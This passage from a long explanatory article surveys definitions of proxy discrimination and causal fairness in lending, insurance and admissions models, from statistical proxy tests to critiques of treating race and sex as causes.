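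The test worked as intended. Sharma designed it for disparate treatment, and it checks whether some value of a feature nearly identifies a person's group. A feature that reveals much less about group can still produce a gap like the lender's, so an auditor who used this test alone would clear the feature most responsible for the disparity.

The result also depends on how thinly the auditor slices the data and on the value of b. If the slices are so thin that each contains one person, they identify everyone's group perfectly, and if one slice contains everyone, it gives no information about group. With b = 2, the threshold falls to 57% and region fails. Sharma suggests taking reference points from features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. An institution that follows this advice builds its earlier judgements about what is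 acceptable into the number.

When a feature fails, lenders usually delete it and lose its predictive value. Sharma proposes altering it instead. For instance, a long credit history indicates that someone is older, but a lender could cap the recorded length so that the longest histories no longer indicate age. Sharma's more general method trains a program to make such corrections using the applicant's other features. On artificial data and a public dataset, the altered features were less informative about group membership, and keeping them gave better predictions than deleting them.

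### Features that settle the question

A stricter definition requires certainty. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, define proxies with logic instead of probabilities. They start from background knowledge K, a list of facts that hold for all real people in the relevant population, and a context Φ, a description that mentions neither the feature nor the protected category. A feature q is a proxy for a category p if, for some context and some values u and v:

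K and Φ do not imply p = v

K, Φ and q = u together imply p = v

At least one real person must also fit the description.

Sonna and Grastien take their example from a German credit dataset that contains no single women borrowing to buy a car, so anyone in the data who is single and wants a car loan must be a man. The program rates a male applicant called Yahya a good risk, and its explanation lists his age, savings, previous loan, marital status and reason for borrowing. These facts guarantee the rating, and gender is not among them. But the only real people who fit them are men, so Sonna and Grastien count the decision as biased.

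The definition catches complex proxies and works on one decision at a time, but it depends heavily on K. Single women with car loans may exist even if one dataset contains none, and finding one such woman would clear Yahya's decision. Long explanations cause the opposite problem, since a description detailed enough to fit only one real person will fit only one sex. The lender's region would never count as a proxy under this definition, because 40% of southerners belong to A.

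Certainty matters in European law too. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, generally can't be justified, but an employer or lender can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule was a proportionate way to reach a legitimate aim. Courts treat a criterion as direct discrimination when it has an "inextricable link" to a protected category, as pregnancy has to sex. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone the rule disadvantaged was a man, although it never mentioned sex.

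Weerts and colleagues argue that the courts are in effect looking for a deterministic connection, meaning that the person would not have met the criterion but for their sex or religion. They add that no court has said so outright and that not all the cases fit this reading. For example, in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

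A perfect correlation isn't enough to establish an inextricable link. All 23 people in the Adult data who were born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept birth in Laos as inextricably linked to ethnic origin, partly because the group is small and partly because the court has refused to presume that everyone from one country shares an ethnic origin. "Husband" is different because the word means a married man.

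### Features that predict only through the category

The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) ask why a feature is useful. On their definition, a neutral-looking feature that harms a protected group is a proxy when its usefulness comes at least partly from its connection with that group. In a set of slides, Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a car insurer that learns who shops at a men's clothing store. Shopping there predicts claims because it reveals gender:

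shopping at the store ← gender → claims

Weerts and colleagues contrast such cases with one in which the correlation is a side effect. Suppose education improves people's vocabulary and makes them less likely to be religious. A program that uses the vocabulary in application letters to judge qualifications would disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary is useful because it reflects education, and it would be just as useful if education had no effect on religion. For Prince and Schwarcz, this may be disparate impact, but it isn't proxy discrimination.

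The US Federal Reserve's definition is similar but stricter. In Sharma's paraphrase, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the target only through its association with a demographic group. The Federal Reserve looked for such proxies in its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) and found that credit scores predicted risk within every major demographic group, so differences between groups can't account for all their predictive value. Sharma objects that, under this kind of definition, whether a feature is a proxy depends on what it is used to predict. A feature could reveal race almost perfectly and still not count as a proxy if it also predicted repayment for some other reason.

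For the lender, the answer depends on who repays. Suppose it lends to everyone as a trial, and consider two possible results:

| Share who repay | A, north | A, south | B, north | B, south | All north | All south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region matters | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Group matters | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% | 74% | 62% |

Region predicts repayment in both rows. If the top row is right, southerners repay 30 points less often than northerners, whether or not the analyst accounts for group. In the bottom row, a 12-point difference between the regions disappears when the analyst compares members of the same group. Region is a proxy in Prince and Schwarcz's sense only in the bottom row.

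Comparing a feature's apparent effect before and after adding the group label is known as a coefficient-shift test. The analyst fits two regressions:

outcome = a + c₁ × feature

outcome = a′ + c₂ × feature + d × group

The shift is c₁ − c₂. A large shift suggests that the feature was a proxy for the group. No shift means that the feature has predictive value of its own, but not that it causes the outcome. For example, southerners might repay less often because local employers pay badly, and they might repay as often as other borrowers if they found better jobs without moving.

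The test can also give arbitrary results when two features are equally informative. Tschantz describes ridge regression, a common method that tends to divide the weight between them. If an analyst starts with one feature and then adds the other, the first one's coefficient falls by half, which makes it look like a proxy for the second. Which feature looks like the proxy therefore depends on the order in which the analyst adds them.

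The result of a fairness test can depend on the formula used for statistical error. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) applied a coefficient-shift test to car insurance premiums quoted by 34 insurers in Illinois. With the usual formula, the test flagged none of the insurers. With a corrected formula, all 34 shifts were statistically significant, and 16 also exceeded the researchers' threshold for size.

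The difference comes from how the two regressions are related. The variance of the shift, which measures its uncertainty, is:

Var(c₁ − c₂) = Var(c₁) + Var(c₂) − 2 × Cov(c₁, c₂)

The usual formula leaves out the covariance term, which would be reasonable if the regressions were fitted to unrelated data. Both use the same prices, so sampling error that raises one coefficient tends to raise the other. Suppose each coefficient has a standard error of $2 and their correlation is 0.95. The standard error of the shift is $2.83 under the usual formula and $0.63 under the full one. A shift of $2 would look like noise under the usual formula but a clear result under the full one.

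Huang and Hooker also found that drivers in minority postcodes paid between $34 and $158 a year more than drivers in white postcodes with comparable risk. Because they had only postcode-level data and had to estimate the racial labels, they present the results as an illustration, not a judgment of any insurer.

Unlike the repayment example, their test uses the insurer's price as the outcome, not the driver's claims. If an analyst used the invented lender's approvals as the outcome, the coefficient for living in the south would be −30 points with or without the group label, because region fully explains the approvals. The test would therefore find no shift whichever row of the table was true. With real insurers, a shift can appear because the auditor's regression only approximates the pricing formula. A test on prices therefore can't replace one on claims if the aim is to learn why a feature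 predicts risk.

### Proxies inside a program

Whether a column in a dataset is a proxy depends on how a program uses it. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, imagine a bank that knows applicants' postcodes, some mostly white and others mostly Black. If it lends only in the white postcodes, it is using postcode in place of race. If it lends in one white postcode and one Black one, postcode still affects the decision, but the rule no longer tracks race. In a more devious version, the bank lends in white postcodes and also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. Many of them will decline, and the extra offers mask the racial pattern in its lending.

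Datta and colleagues therefore search the program's code for intermediate steps, such as "is this postcode one of the white ones?" A step counts as proxy use if it is strongly associated with the category and also influences the final decision. They measure the association as:

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the result of the step, Z is the protected category and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 1 when X and Z perfectly predict each other and 0 when they are unrelated. Prediction has to work in both directions, so a full postcode may predict race very well and still fall short, because race doesn't predict which of many postcodes someone lives in. The answer to the yes-or-no question about white postcodes does predict race, and race predicts the answer, so the definition picks out the part of the information that the bank is misusing.

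They measure influence by replacing the step's result for one person with that of another person chosen at random, and calculating how often the decision changes. If the invented lender lent only in the north, the influence of region would be 0.5, because half of these swaps would move an applicant across the boundary. Region's association with group would be only 0.07. Someone has to set minimum values for both numbers, and region would not count as a proxy if the minimum for association were above 0.07.

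Datta and colleagues examine a program's code because they prove that no definition of proxy use based only on how inputs map to decisions can meet four reasonable requirements. For example, swapping an input for a perfect substitute shouldn't change the verdict, and a program whose inputs are unrelated to race shouldn't count as using a proxy for it. Because their definition depends on the code, two programs that make the same decision about every applicant can receive different verdicts if they are written differently. An auditor also needs access to the code, and the method can miss many weak proxies that together have a large influence.

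Even a clear case of proxy use isn't automatically wrong on this account. Datta and colleagues leave that judgment to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person who decides which uses are acceptable. They wrote, for example, that US law at the time didn't treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even when the correlation was strong, because people can choose their hairstyle.

### Proxies and resolving variables

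Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define a proxy using both a causal graph and moral judgement. A feature can be a proxy only if it is a descendant of the protected category, which means that a chain of arrows in the graph leads from the category to the feature. A person's name or the language they speak at home might qualify. The modeller then judges which descendants should not affect the decision and labels those as proxies.

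The requirement of descent excludes some features that most people would call proxies. Tschantz mentions an employer that wants workers with low healthcare costs and asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both the willingness and the low costs, and neither causes the other.

A resolving variable is also a descendant of the category, but the modeller accepts the category's influence on it as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley case, someone who regards choice of department as resolving will see no discrimination in the part of the admissions gap that arises through that choice.

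These two labels support two attitudes to a causal graph. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical viewpoint, every path from the category to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. On the benevolent viewpoint, every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. The lender's graph has just one path, which runs from group through region to the decision. If the modeller labels region a proxy, the lender discriminates, because a decision free of proxy discrimination would satisfy:

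P(decision | do(region = north)) = P(decision | do(region = south))

For the lender, the approval rates on the two sides are 80% and 50%.

If the modeller labels region a resolving variable, the same lender is cleared of discrimination. If region is labelled neither a proxy nor a resolving variable, the sceptic objects and the benevolent observer doesn't. The data and the arrows are the same each time. In a later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus describes such "deliberate judgment calls" as central to the approach.

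Once the modeller has chosen a proxy, deleting its column may not remove its effect. Suppose that living in the south lowers a household's savings by $2,000 because local wages are lower. A lender that ignores region but looks at savings still penalizes southerners for where they live. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to cancel this effect when it is a simple addition or subtraction. The lender keeps both columns and bases its score on:

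savings − β × south

Here β is −$2,000 and "south" is 1 for southerners and 0 for everyone else, so the formula adds the missing $2,000 back to each southerner's savings. If members of B have less money for reasons unrelated to region, the formula doesn't change that difference, which is acceptable from the benevolent viewpoint. β is hard to find because the raw difference in savings between the regions also reflects who lives in each.

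Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the recorded variables can determine in general whether a predictor is free of unresolved influence, however much data it uses. Their proof compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, the best predictor uses a feature that the category has influenced in a way the modeller accepts. In the other, it gets the same number by adding the category itself to a different feature. Every statistic that an auditor could compute is identical in both worlds. The example depends on effects that cancel or coincide exactly, and under assumptions that rule this out, data can sometimes distinguish the two worlds. But designers who try to make a predictor fair often aim for this kind of cancellation.

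Kilbertus and colleagues also had a practical reason for working with proxies. A researcher can change the name on a job application, but it is much harder to say what changing the applicant's race would mean. In their test for proxy discrimination, they therefore never intervene on the category, although their causal graph still contains an arrow from the category to the proxy.

### Strong proxies and false records

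Whether a proxy does harm depends partly on a model's training data. In *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering the training data in seven datasets in controlled ways and leaving the test data unchanged. In some runs they removed members of the disadvantaged group. In others they introduced label bias by changing some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones, as if a bank had recorded good borrowers as defaulters.

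They then measured the gap between the groups in true positive rates. This rate is the share of people with a favourable recorded outcome whom the model correctly identifies. To measure proxy strength, they trained a second model to guess each person's group from the other features. Its score is the AUC that Lahoti and colleagues also used, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The table gives the gaps in percentage points:

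| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Original data | Group removed from training | 20% of favourable outcomes changed | All favourable outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (NIH), women | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Income (Adult), unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime rates, non-white communities | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Income (Adult), women | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
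| Skin conditions, darker skin | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment (Folktables), non-white people | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing the whole group from training usually changed little, while label bias often widened the gap greatly. Label bias did the most damage where proxies were strong. With strong proxies, a model can learn to associate bad outcomes with features that distinguish the disadvantaged group. With weak proxies, it can't tell the groups apart well, so the false records lower its predictions for both. That is why the COMPAS gap barely changed even when every favourable outcome for Black defendants was falsely recorded as unfavourable. The model also became worse at identifying favourable outcomes among white defendants.

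As Ceccon and colleagues deleted the features most correlated with the protected category one by one, label bias had less effect on the gap. This is some of the best evidence that proxies themselves contribute to unfairness, because the researchers changed the proxies and observed the effect. It also suggests that the same column can be fairly harmless in one dataset and damaging in another. The lender's region would score 0.71 on their scale, about the same as all the COMPAS features together.

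The researchers had expected underrepresentation to matter more. With 20% of favourable outcomes changed, training without the disadvantaged group gave an equal or smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though most of these differences were within the margin of error. But leaving a group out probably does little harm only when the features predict the outcome similarly for everyone. The test data may themselves contain label bias. In COMPAS, for example, the recorded outcome depends partly on whom the police arrest.

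Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "Data Bias Profile" that measures each problem. Group sizes and proxy strength are easy to compute from labelled data. Label bias is harder to measure because nobody has marked the false entries, so developers instead look for signs that a model distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones less well in the disadvantaged group. This could also happen if that group's outcomes were harder to predict.

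### Rules for regulators

Regulators have to act without an agreed definition of a proxy. In January 2024, New York's financial regulator proposed that insurers' data and models must not be based "in any way" on a protected class, according to Mondaq's *New York State Department of Financial Services Issues Proposed Artificial Intelligence Circular*. If that covered every feature that helps predict race or sex, insurers could use almost nothing. In the letter it adopted that July, the regulator expects insurers to analyse outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination and to show that the data and systems are actuarially valid, according to Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024). Insurers must document a three-step assessment (Alston & Bird, 2024). Huang and Hooker think the tests in the New York and Colorado rules effectively check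 for proxy discrimination and for unequal prices at equal risk, although neither state names the standard it is testing.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) suggests comparing tools instead of banning proxies. Fagan imagines a bank that predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. Both features lose all their predictive power once the bank adds marital status, because they only indicated who had divorced. If another tool predicts defaults equally well with features less connected to marital status, the bank should have to use it. More generally, a decision-maker should choose the tool with the least total proxy power among those equally accurate. Where a tool with less proxy power is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could cap proxy power. Fagan would leave plaintiffs to find the better tool, provided they can get the data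 to test it.

A court could apply this proposal without having to draw a causal graph or decide whether a feature is a proxy. But some of its legal basis in lending is gone, because Fagan relied partly on the disparate-impact test, which federal lending rules no longer include. Two tools can also be equally accurate at predicting a bad target. If the bank's records overstated defaults among divorced people, a tool that avoided proxies for divorce would look less accurate than it was.

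The invented lender can learn from correlations that southerners are more likely to belong to B and, with repayment records, whether region still predicts repayment among members of the same group. Correlations alone aren't enough to establish whether a southerner who moved north would repay more often. For that, the lender needs either an experiment or assumptions about what else differs between the regions. Suppose it learned that living in the south makes people miss payments, because there is less work there. Region would then be both a cause of default and a proxy for group B, and someone would still have to decide whether a lender may refuse people for living where work is scarce.

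## Does a causal test require race or sex to be a separable trait?

In a well-known causal test of discrimination, researchers change only the name on a résumé. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington.

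They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in Chicago what race each one suggested. They dropped names such as Jerome, which was more common among Black babies than white babies but that many people did not recognise as a Black name.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, so the rate for white names was 50% higher. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

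Because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, the two sets of résumés had the same qualifications on average, and only the names can explain the gap. Strictly, the experiment measures the effect of a cue, something a decision-maker sees or hears and uses to infer race. The researchers acknowledge that some employers may have missed the cue, and that Black applicants with less distinctive names might fare differently. They counted callbacks, not job offers.

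### Counterfactual fairness

Changing a name tests how an employer responds to two otherwise identical files. It doesn't test for the influence of race on the rest of the file, such as where someone lives or went to school. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a stricter standard that covers this influence too. A prediction is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same one as a member of another group, once everything that depends on group had changed accordingly:

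P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

A is the person's group, X is their other recorded features, and Ŷ(a′) is the prediction they would have received as a member of group a′. The two sides must be equal for every possible prediction y and every group a′.

In one of their examples, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. To add some numbers, suppose a driver's taste for red is U + 2A, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for members of that group and 0 for everyone else. If a member's taste for red is 5, her U must be 3. Setting A to 0 while keeping U at 3 shows that her taste for red would have been 3 if she had belonged to another group.

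An insurer that charges $100 per point of taste for red would charge her $500, but only $300 if she belonged to another group, so its price fails the test. The insurer can pass by subtracting 2A from her taste for red before setting the price, which makes the price $300 either way. The insurer needs to know her race to do this. Deleting the race column would leave the unfair price in place.

The invented lender also fails, because northerners from group A would have been more likely to live in the south if they had belonged to group B.

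Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that the causal modelling adds little, because any program that meets the standard also gives each group the same distribution of predictions, and any program that does this can be made to meet the standard with a trivial change. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence. The first half of Rosenblatt's argument seems right in simple diagrams, where nothing influences both a person's group and the prediction. But equal distributions alone don't guarantee what Kusner and colleagues want, that each individual would have received the same prediction in another group.

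*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that their standard also requires choosing which alternative world to imagine. Jessica's blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* quotes an example from the philosopher Lily Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart might have the same average at the same school, or 3.9 once an analyst adjusts for that school's racial gap in grades, or 3.82 at a different school nearby. An employer could treat Jamal the same as one of these counterparts and worse than another.

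### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Counterfactual fairness forbids every influence of the category on the decision, including influences that many people would accept. Researchers who want to allow some of them divide the effect by path. They often illustrate this with the Berkeley admissions case, in which men's overall advantage vanished within departments:

sex → department → admission

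sex → admission

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, turn a simplified version of this diagram into two equations. "Male" is 1 for men and 0 for women, and "science" is 1 for applicants to science departments and 0 for everyone else:

chance of applying to science = 0.5 + λ × male

chance of admission = 0.1 + α × male + β × science

The gap between men and women is then α + λβ. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the Berkeley gap, which they put at 14 percentage points, with α = 0, β = 0.7 and λ = 0.2. Here, men apply to science more often, science departments admit more of their applicants, and the university ignores sex. If α were 0.14 and λ were 0, the gap would be the same size, but the university would favour men directly.

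To separate these possibilities, write Y(s, D(t)) for the chance of admission when the university sees an applicant of sex s who applies to the department they would have chosen as sex t:

direct effect = Y(man, D(woman)) − Y(woman, D(woman))

indirect effect = Y(woman, D(man)) − Y(woman, D(woman))

With Plečko and Bareinboim's numbers, women have a 45% chance of admission. If the university saw them as men but the women chose the same departments, their chance would still be 45%, so the direct effect is zero. If they chose departments as men do but the university still saw them as women, their chance would rise to 59%, so the indirect effect is 14 percentage points.

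These are called natural effects because applicants keep the department they would have chosen as one sex or the other. A controlled direct effect is the change in outcome when an analyst assigns everyone to the same department and changes only their sex. Some researchers also measure a spurious effect, the part of a gap that arises because group membership is associated with something else that affects the outcome, such as age (*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, 2025).

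Path-specific fairness lets an auditor prohibit some causal paths and permit others. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) describes the rule as requiring zero effect along each prohibited path. Race may affect a student's educational opportunities, which affect both her academic preparation and her access to coaching for an admissions test. A university might accept differences in preparation but want to remove the effect of coaching.

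Suppose a Black applicant scored 1,100, and if she had been white, she would have gained 90 points from better preparation and 60 from coaching. The university would compare its decision about her with the decision it would make at 1,160. Under counterfactual fairness, it would use 1,250 instead.

Plečko and Bareinboim bring many of these measures together in their Fairness Map. Their Standard Fairness Model is a template for drawing the diagram. It sorts variables into the protected category, the outcome, mediators that the category may influence, and confounders that it doesn't influence. They connect the direct effect with disparate treatment and use the other paths to assess disparate impact, leaving out any paths that a business can justify.

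The results depend heavily on this sorting. Plečko and Bareinboim give postcode as an example of a confounder, but the history of redlining suggests that race influences where people live. The invented lender's entire 12.5-point gap is an indirect effect of group if an auditor calls region a mediator, but spurious if the auditor calls it a confounder.

### The objection from modularity

Dividing a gap in this way requires modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one equation without changing the others. To find the indirect effect at Berkeley, for example, the analyst sets women's chance of choosing science equal to men's and leaves the admission equation unchanged.

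Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to this step. If the two equations can change separately, sex must be something that would stay the same even if women and men chose the same subjects. They call this "Sex-On-Its-Own" and argue that only an inherent trait of the individual could be like this. But on their thick account of sex, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. Without that expectation, sex would mean something different, and we would have no reason to assume that an admissions committee would respond to it as it does now.

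Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with being Catholic. An analyst might draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. If the diagram were modular, all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a synagogue, and "Catholic" would remain the same cause with the same other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is absurd because Mass and the papacy help make Catholicism what it is, which they call a constitutive relation. A water molecule has a similar relation to its atoms, since it is no longer water if it loses a hydrogen atom.

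They use another comparison to explain why they think this matters morally. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but not wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because society doesn't treat people differently based on their earlobes. If "sex" in the diagram is only a bodily trait, the arrow from sex to admission represents something like a dislike of earlobes. The social patterns that make sex discrimination especially wrong appear elsewhere in the diagram, as separate effects.

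The earlobe example shows that social patterns help explain why discrimination is wrong, but it doesn't show that these patterns are part of sex itself. Someone with a thin account of sex could say the patterns are facts about how society treats women, which would leave sex as a separable trait. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say a full defence of their view of social categories is beyond the scope of their paper. Their objection therefore depends on whether choice of department is part of the category of sex.

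The answer also depends on how large a change the analyst imagines. One woman who applies to study physics doesn't change what it means to be a woman, just as one Catholic who skips Mass doesn't change Catholicism. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this but reply that causal diagrams are supposed to describe general relationships. If all women started choosing departments as men do, the stereotype might well disappear, and the admission equation could change with it.

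Changing even one applicant's file can create a problem for a causal test. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give the example of an applicant who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If a researcher changes the applicant's race from Black to white but leaves Howard on the résumé, the degree may mean something different to an employer. Mossé and colleagues still think causal models can represent discrimination, and theirs is one of several replies that redefine the cause.

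### How much detail to draw

Hu raises a related problem in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020). A direct effect is whatever remains of the total effect after the analyst has drawn the indirect ones, so it can change even when the analyst's beliefs about the world do not. Her example is a labour market that steers Black and white workers into different jobs. Suppose this steering accounts for $3 of a $5 hourly wage gap. If the diagram has only a single arrow from race to wages, the direct effect is $5. If the analyst adds job type to the diagram, the direct effect falls to $2.

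Two experts could agree on every fact about these workers and still report different amounts of discrimination. One of them might make the direct effect disappear by adding variables for neighbourhood, schooling and family history. Hu argues that statistics can't settle which variables count as separate from race.

Hu also applies this to the résumé experiment. Researchers gave Jamal and Greg the same work history, but they didn't try to match their favourite colours or their pets. They had already judged that work history, unlike a favourite colour, could justify different treatment. A gap in callbacks between Katies and Claires wouldn't persuade anyone that employers were prejudiced against Claires, because people named Claire aren't a social group in the relevant sense. Hu agrees that the experiment is evidence of racial discrimination, but she denies that discrimination consists of the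 gap it measures.

### Kohler-Hausmann on race

Issa Kohler-Hausmann had already made the objection about race in a law review article, illustrated with a television sketch. In 1984 the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up for *Saturday Night Live* and went around New York to see how people would treat him as a white man. Like a résumé experiment, the sketch changes the signs of race and leaves the person the same.

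Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong because it treats race like a drug given to one of two identical patients. To fit race into this model, a researcher must reduce it to signs such as skin colour or a name. But these signs matter only because slavery, segregation and other institutions gave them meaning, and they affect how people interpret everything else about a person.

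She also argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", a term she takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A thick concept such as "chivalry" describes an action as well as evaluating it, while a thin one such as "bad" only evaluates it. Using a thick concept correctly therefore requires some knowledge of a society. In her view, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To identify discrimination, we therefore need an account of what the category is and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated.

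In her pregnancy example, an employer might say that it dismissed a woman because she needed physical accommodations at work, not because she was pregnant. To call this pregnancy discrimination, we have to recognise that such needs are part of what pregnancy involves and judge that an employer should accommodate them. Asking what would have happened if she had the same needs but wasn't pregnant would wrongly treat those needs as separate from her pregnancy.

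If she is right, lawyers can't distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact by saying that race caused one and something merely correlated with race caused the other. They would need another reason to treat the two differently. But courts still use causal language. In a 2020 sex discrimination case, the US Supreme Court said its test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

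Neither version of the objection implies that researchers should stop testing for discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann says résumé experiments can provide evidence of it. She thinks they persuade people because most of us already believe applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to keep building models and to add "constitutive diagrams" that show which social facts make a category what it is.

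Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leaves the account of race and the moral theory for others to supply, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't show how to get from a constitutive diagram to an estimate for a particular lender or university. Two auditors with different moral theories could therefore reach different verdicts from the same records. Kohler-Hausmann would answer that this already happens when expert witnesses argue over which variables to control for, and that they should argue about the moral question openly.

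### Changes that nobody could make

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which sums up an older objection to treating race and sex as causes. They held that something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could, at least in principle, expose people to it or withhold it, as with a drug. On their view, a person's race fails this test. Holland wrote, in a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, that for an attribute to change, a unit must "change in some way and no longer be the same unit".

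Judea Pearl and others reply that a change can be meaningful even if nobody can carry it out. The moon causes tides although we can't move it, and we can calculate what would happen if it were farther away. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite a defence of this kind, Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour's 2014 commentary *Race and Sex Are Causes*.

This answers the demand for a practicable experiment well, but it doesn't address the objection from modularity. We can calculate the effect of moving the moon because the law of gravity would stay the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anything comparable would stay the same if we removed the social patterns around sex. Even if we could make the change, we wouldn't know whether we had changed the thing we meant to study. Holland's remark about the unit no longer being the same is closer to this worry than his slogan is.

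### Rules that lead to worse results

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that many causal fairness rules would produce bad policies even if modularity held and the analyst knew the correct diagram. They consider college officials who all want more of the admitted students to graduate but differ in how much they value diversity. They prove that in almost every case, a policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is Pareto dominated, meaning that there is another policy with the same number of places that all these officials would prefer.

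They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated applicants from two racial groups. One group has fewer educational opportunities on average, which lowers its test scores. The college sees only race and test score. Under counterfactual fairness, its best option is to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score. The same is true if the college prohibits only the path that runs directly from educational opportunities to test scores. Another policy would admit more students from the disadvantaged group and produce more graduates.

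A smaller example shows why the college ends up with a lottery. Suppose scores are either high or low, high scorers in group A have a 90% chance of admission, and nobody has a better one. The rule requires that these applicants would also have had a 90% chance, on average, as members of group B, where some of them would have had low scores. Since 90% is the maximum, the average can reach it only if low scorers in B have a 90% chance too. By the same rule, low scorers in A must also have a 90% chance, because they would all have had one as members of B.

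The argument assumes that changing someone's group could lead to either score. The red-car example avoids the problem because group membership shifts every driver's taste by exactly two points, which the insurer can subtract. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare. If the college also considered age, and race had no effect on age, the rule would allow it to select students by age but still not by test score. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare broader groups of applicants and don't require a lottery, but the resulting policies are usually still dominated.

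Nilforoshan and colleagues also examine a family of rules about how people would fare under each decision. One requires a college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who wouldn't. Policies that follow such rules are almost always dominated as well. A weaker rule requires only that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each race would have graduated if admitted. Policies that follow it can sometimes avoid being dominated, but not in the simulated college.

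"Worse for everyone" here means worse for every official with preferences of this kind. Some applicants would do better in a lottery than under any policy that considered their scores. Someone who thinks people have a right not to lose a place because of their race might also accept that respecting this right means fewer graduates. But probably few supporters of counterfactual fairness set out to defend a lottery, and the rule can harm the group it was supposed to protect.

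Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest choosing policies by their expected results, including any value a college places on diversity. The college would still need to estimate the causal effect of admission on an applicant's chance of graduating. The college can either admit or reject the same applicant, so this estimate doesn't depend on what it would mean to change the applicant's race.

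## Can a socially constructed category still be a cause?

A person who claims disparate treatment seems to be saying that her race made the difference. The leading accounts define a cause as something that makes a difference when everything else is equal. Hu (2026), in *Racial difference and difference-making*, points out that treating race as a cause in this sense is hard to reconcile with the view, now held by most scholars, that social inequalities are part of what defines race.

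Philosophers and social scientists have offered several replies, and most of them change what counts as the cause.

### Race as the decision-maker perceives it

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the perception of race instead of race itself. The employer or prosecutor then receives the "treatment", as a patient in a trial receives a drug, by coming to believe that the person in the file is Black or white.

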